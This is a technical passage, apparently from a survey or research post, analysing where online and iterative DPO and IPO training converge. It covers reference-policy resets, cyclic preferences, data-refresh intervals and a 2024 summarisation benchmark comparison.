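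Tuning τ can make the two losses roughly agree on ordinary preferences, but not on nearly certain ones at the same time. Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer 1% of the time and a bad one 99% of the time, and the judge prefers the good one with probability 0.99. IPO at τ = 0.1 raises the good answer to 58%. DPO at τ = 0.5, roughly the matching strength for ordinary preferences, raises it to 99%. As Paulus and colleagues note, DPO's implied reward has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the KL penalty. This helps DPO correct a bad reference policy but also makes it more vulnerable to an overconfident judge.

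### Where online DPO comes to rest

The expected online DPO update follows from the same argument as for online IPO. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of p − σ(τg), so the two halves of the gradient add up, and the descent direction is

2τ E_{y∼π}[ ∇log π(y) ( p(y ≻ π) − E_{y'∼π}[ σ( τ(s(y) − s(y')) ) ] ) ]

With full support and a free logit for each response, this is zero only if

p(y ≻ π) = E_{y'∼π}[ σ( τ(s(y) − s(y')) ) ]  for every y

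The left-hand side is the response's actual win probability against the policy, and the right-hand side is the win probability that the scores τ s(y) predict. Online DPO therefore stops when the policy's scores are the Bradley–Terry fit to comparisons among its own responses.

If preferences follow Bradley–Terry with scores r(y), the usual RLHF solution, proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ), meets this condition. It predicts preferences correctly for every pair, so it doesn't matter which policy generated the pairs. This is Theorem F.7 of Calandriello and colleagues, although the printed theorem attributes the offline half of the result to IPO, while the proof is about DPO. Under Bradley–Terry, sampling online can help DPO find its solution but doesn't change that solution, whereas it usually changes IPO's.

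Chen and colleagues prove the converse, that DPO's solution depends on the sampling distribution unless Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Their proof concentrates the sampling on one pair at a time, which forces the scores to match the preference for that pair. A solution that stayed the same under all sampling distributions would therefore have to match the preference for every pair, which is possible only if Bradley–Terry holds.

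Lemma F.5 of Calandriello and colleagues asks when the regularised equilibrium π_τ is also a stationary point of online DPO. At the equilibrium, τ(s(y) − s(y')) is the difference between two win probabilities, so the condition becomes

p(y ≻ π_τ) = E_{y'∼π_τ}[ σ( p(y ≻ π_τ) − p(y' ≻ π_τ) ) ]  for every y

They remark that this condition seems difficult to satisfy. Their Theorem F.6 shows that with two responses it fails unless the preference is even. But it holds in symmetric rock–paper–scissors with a uniform reference, where the equilibrium is uniform and every response wins against it half the time.

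All the exceptions are of this kind. Suppose the response with the highest win probability against π_τ has a lead of a over 1/2. For positive x, σ(x) exceeds 1/2 by at most x/4. The average lead under π_τ is zero, so the right-hand side exceeds 1/2 by at most a/4. The two sides can be equal only if a ≤ a/4, which requires a to be zero. Every response then wins half the time against π_τ, and the equilibrium formula gives the reference policy. At equal τ, online DPO and online IPO therefore share the equilibrium only when the reference is already the equilibrium.

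Online DPO at 4τ has nearly the same stationary point as online IPO at τ if all the win probabilities against the equilibrium are near 1/2, because σ is then almost a straight line with slope 1/4 over the relevant range. In the game with A, B and C, online IPO's equilibrium at τ = 0.1 is (0.392, 0.225, 0.383), and online DPO at τ = 0.4 has a stationary point within 0.001 of it. At τ = 0.1, online DPO's stationary point is about (0.352, 0.217, 0.431), which is closer than online IPO's to the unregularised equilibrium of (1/3, 2/9, 4/9).

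This holds beyond the example. As τ goes to zero, the scores of responses that keep a substantial probability must converge to a common value, so each of these responses wins half the time against the policy. The remaining responses have scores no higher than that, so they win at most half the time. Any limit of online DPO's stationary points is therefore an equilibrium of the unregularised game. Like the result for online IPO, this result describes only where training could stop. Calandriello and colleagues are right that online DPO lacks online IPO's exact link to self-play in the regularised game, but it can still respond to cycles because it refits its scores to the policy's current responses.

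### Iterative DPO

*PILAF* (2025) describes the basic loop, in which the current model writes responses to all the prompts at the start of each iteration, annotators label them, and the model trains on the resulting dataset. This description does not specify whether the reference policy changes between iterations, and papers that use the name "iterative DPO" differ on this.

*LegalDrill* (2026) describes T rounds of "iterative online DPO" with a fixed reference model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) defines iterative DPO so that each round's final model becomes the reference for the next. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses two rounds, with the supervised model as the reference in the first and the model from the first round as the reference in the second.

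The data refresh schedule, the treatment of the reference and the loss can be chosen independently. IPO can also run in rounds. With a fixed reference, each exact round is a full best response, which overshoots in the three-response game when τ is small. As τ decreases, DPO begins to overshoot before IPO does. Chen and colleagues study a symmetric cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 1/2 + a. Their results, converted to τ, show that exact on-policy rounds with a fixed reference become unstable below about 0.58a for IPO and 2.3a for DPO, a factor of four. If each response beats the next 80% of the time, these limits are 0.17 and 0.69.

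Iterative DPO also overlaps with game-based methods. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) examines Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which, like iterative DPO, samples responses, rates them and trains on the preferred and rejected ones. DNO draws several candidates per prompt, adds a response from a stronger teacher model and keeps only pairs whose ratings differ by a wide margin. The margin allows a DPO-like contrastive loss to replace the regression required by the theory, but it isn't needed for convergence to a Nash equilibrium. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) lists the practical DNO loss, with the previous round's policy as its reference, alongside other game-based methods such as INPO and SPPO.

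### What happens when the reference moves

Suppose each round samples from the current policy π_t, uses π_t as the reference as well, and minimises the IPO loss exactly. The new policy is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( p(y ≻ π_t) / τ )

Starting from π_ref, the factors multiply, so after T rounds

π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( Σ_{t<T} p(y ≻ π_t) / τ )

This is the multiplicative-weights method with a step size of 1/τ, applied to the unregularised game. The win probabilities summed over T rounds equal T times the win probability against the average of the policies so far, so the policy after T rounds is a best response to that average at regularisation strength τ/T. For example, ten rounds at τ = 1 hold the policy to the original reference only as strongly as one round at τ = 0.1.

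If preferences form a cycle, the latest policy doesn't settle at a mixed equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove this for the symmetric cycle at every τ. In the game with A, B and C, a small displacement from the unregularised equilibrium nearly doubles each round at τ = 0.1 and grows by about 1.3% per round at τ = 1. With a fixed reference, a round at τ = 1 would shrink a displacement from that method's own equilibrium by more than 80%. The average policy does better, but under the standard bound for multiplicative weights, the best opponent could still win up to 1/2 + 1/(8τ) of the time after many rounds, which is 62.5% at τ = 1.

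For DPO under Bradley–Terry, each exact round multiplies the policy by exp(r(y)/τ), which gives

π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( T r(y) / τ )

This is the RLHF solution at strength τ/T, and its probability concentrates on the highest-scoring response as the rounds continue.

Changing the loss to IPO slows this down but does not prevent it. The table shows the probability of the better of two responses when p = 0.9, τ = 1 and the original reference is uniform.

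| Rounds | IPO, fixed reference | IPO, reset reference | DPO, fixed reference | DPO, reset reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 60% | 88% | 90% | 99.998% |
| 10 | 60% | 98% | 90% | over 99.999% |

Chen and colleagues prove that, with a fully reset reference, training with either loss eventually produces a policy that always gives the top response, provided preferences are strongly transitive and no two neighbouring responses in the ranking are equivalent. They also show that when preferences form a cycle, rounds of DPO can oscillate, as rounds of IPO do.

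They also consider a partial reset, in which the reference for the next round is a geometric mixture with weight w on the current policy and 1 − w on the original reference. With IPO and on-policy data, the log-ratios then follow

s_{t+1}(y) = w s_t(y) + p(y ≻ π_t)/τ + c

where c is the same for every response. This is exactly a mirror-descent step of size 1/τ, and its fixed point is the regularised equilibrium at strength (1 − w)τ. For example, rounds at τ = 0.4 with w = 0.75 aim for the equilibrium at τ = 0.1. They are the quarter steps that spiralled in towards it in the three-response game, where full best responses at τ = 0.1 spiralled out. A partial reset can therefore stabilise training in rounds while keeping a link to the original model.

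Chen and colleagues ran their formulas for 3,000 rounds on preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. They took four responses per prompt and compared each pair on a randomly chosen attribute, such as correctness or verbosity, which produced 118 cyclic sets of preferences and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. More resetting led to wider oscillations in the cyclic sets and more concentrated policies in the transitive ones. The simulation updates four probabilities directly and doesn't train a language model. The cycles come partly from the random choice of attributes, so their number is weak evidence of how often people's preferences cycle.

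### Why developers reset it anyway

A fixed reference limits how much training can correct. In the earlier example, π_ref made the worse response e⁸ times as likely as the better one, and training on unanimous labels at τ = 0.1 still left the worse response e³ times as likely. If the reference then moves to the new policy, a second IPO round makes the better response e² times as likely, or about 7 to 1. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) argues that a fixed reference also limits DPO. If the reference almost never gives the preferred response, the log-ratio gap becomes very large as training raises that response's probability, so the loss saturates and provides almost no gradient.

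Some experiments support moving the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that M-DPO worked better with a moving reference than a fixed one. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that splitting a preference dataset into three stages and updating the reference between them beat a single stage of DPO. Neither result shows what happens over many rounds, where the theory predicts problems.

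The argument against resetting the reference is that mistakes accumulate. *TPMM-DPO* points out that if noisy labels distort one round's policy, using that policy as the next reference builds the distortion into the next objective. In the earlier example of a judge that overrates a style of answer, one IPO round at τ = 0.1 raises the style from 0.1% of answers to 0.7%. If the reference is reset after each round, the style reaches about 5% after two rounds and 96% after five.

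*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested a version of iterative DPO that restarts from the initial model every cycle. Neither of the two traits tracked in this setting, one of which was misanthropy, grew stronger over the cycles. This is the expected result if gains can't compound, but restarting resets both the weights and the reference model, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

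### How often the data need refreshing

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates responses. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the DPO loss on two tasks. For maths, a program checked the final answers, and each pair combined a correct solution with an incorrect one. For general instructions, a reward model scored several responses, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair.

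The maths columns give accuracy. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a length-adjusted win rate judged by GPT-4, and Arena-Hard gives a benchmark score judged by GPT-4o.

| Updates between refreshes | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never refreshed (offline) | 53.7 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | 35.1 | – | – |
| 10 | 57.2 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
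| 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| 1 (online) | 58.7 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

In maths, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every one, within the error of the tests. Tang and colleagues likewise found that slightly stale pairs do no harm. Refreshing less often also saves time, because many machines can generate a large batch of responses in parallel. For general instructions, Lanchantin and colleagues found an interval of 100 too unstable. The training set had only 1,000 prompts, so 32 updates already covered all of them. At an interval of 10, the Arena-Hard score was seven points below the fully online score, well outside the reported margins of error, although Lanchantin and colleagues describe the shorter intervals as similar to fully online training.

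In maths, keeping the reference policy fixed during online training made responses more likely to become extremely short, and the reward on held-out problems fell as responses got shorter. Updating the reference along with the generator reduced this risk. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that the shortening was caused by a mixture of very short and very long responses in the samples. The theory predicts that updating the reference removes the long-run anchor, but a run can end long before that causes trouble.

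These results can't show whether the choice between DPO and IPO matters. The reward model and the answer checker both give each response a score, so the preferences can't form a cycle. The choice of loss also matters less the more often the reference moves. If the reference is the current policy at every update, the gap g is zero at every gradient computation. Both losses then increase g on a labelled pair, with a gradient of magnitude 1/τ under IPO and τ/2 under DPO. Both methods become self-play without a KL penalty.

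### The 2024 comparison on summarisation

Calandriello and colleagues compared online versions of several losses on their 770-million-parameter summarisation model, using PaLM 2 for the final evaluation. A 3-billion-parameter preference model labelled the pairs for every method except the reinforcement-learning (RL) baseline, which used a reward model.

For each method other than RL, they chose the settings and checkpoint that did best against a fixed RL model, then trained again with three random seeds. Each pair of methods therefore had nine match-ups, each on 2,000 prompts. The comparison also included SLiC, a method whose loss widens the gap between winner and loser only until it reaches 1/τ.

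| Opponent | Opponent's best τ | Online IPO's win rate | Standard deviation over match-ups | Opponent's win rate against RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 1 | 51.5% | 2.4 | 77.8% |
| DPO | 5 | 60.8% | 3.8 | 72.7% |
| SLiC | 10 | 60.8% | 2.5 | 72.8% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 0.008 | 62.1% | 3.0 | 72.9% |
| RL | 0.05 | 79.1% | 1.2 | – |

Online IPO's lead over DPO is nearly three times the standard deviation between match-ups, so differences between seeds probably don't explain it. The tuning was less even across methods. SLiC did best at the largest τ listed, so a larger value might have improved it. The best τ for Nash-MD-PG, 0.008, isn't among the values in the described sweep. It is also 125 times smaller than online IPO's, so the two methods were optimizing toward the equilibria of very different games. We therefore can't tell from online IPO's win over Nash-MD-PG how much the contrastive gradient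 helped.

The inference that online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash optimum has another problem besides the high win rate against RL: the comparison included no opponents trained specifically to beat them. In the three-response game, always answering A beats all five of these policies:

- always answering B (90%)
- an even mixture of B and C (60%)
- the uniform reference (57%)
- the offline IPO policy learned from uniform data at τ = 0.1 (54%)
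- the regularised equilibrium itself at τ = 0.1 (51%)

Always answering C beats always answering A 70% of the time, but a player who saw only these results might conclude that always answering A was close to optimal.

The summarisation results also look like a simple ranking by quality. If each method has a single Bradley–Terry score, set by its win rate against RL, online IPO should beat DPO, SLiC and Nash-MD-PG about 59% of the time each and IPO-MD 52%. The measured rates are all within about 1.2 standard deviations of these predictions. The table shows no sign of a cycle among the methods, so it can't be used to distinguish a policy that is hard to exploit from one that writes better summaries.

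Using a different judge for evaluation weakens the inference further. The training target is the equilibrium of the 3-billion-parameter model's preferences, but the win rates are based on PaLM 2's preferences, and a policy at one judge's equilibrium may be easy to beat under another's. The results are good evidence that online IPO worked better than online DPO on this task, but they only weakly support the explanation that it did so by approaching an equilibrium.

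Calandriello and colleagues also plotted performance against RL as τ varied. Online IPO and online DPO performed very similarly at small values, but IPO's win rate fell much faster at larger ones, as expected from their different targets. At τ = 10 and p = 0.9, IPO's target gap is only 0.04, so the policy should hardly move from the reference. DPO's gap is 0.22, about the same as IPO's at τ = 1.8. At small τ, both targets may be too far away to reach in 30,000 steps, in which case the penalty would make little difference to either method.

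In another of their plots, online IPO took longer to reach its best performance when τ was larger. This fits the theory less well, because a larger τ puts the target closer to the starting policy.

Later direct comparisons of online IPO and online DPO are hard to find. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* compares its own algorithm with INPO and XPO over three rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The algorithm scores 4.3 points higher on Arena-Hard than INPO with default settings, but the paper does not test online IPO. The closest later comparison is the safety training by Paulus and colleagues, where the IPO and DPO losses led to the same attack success rate on the Qwen model. That training used the delayed sampler, so it did not test online IPO in its original form, but it gives no sign that the 2024 advantage carries over to other tasks.
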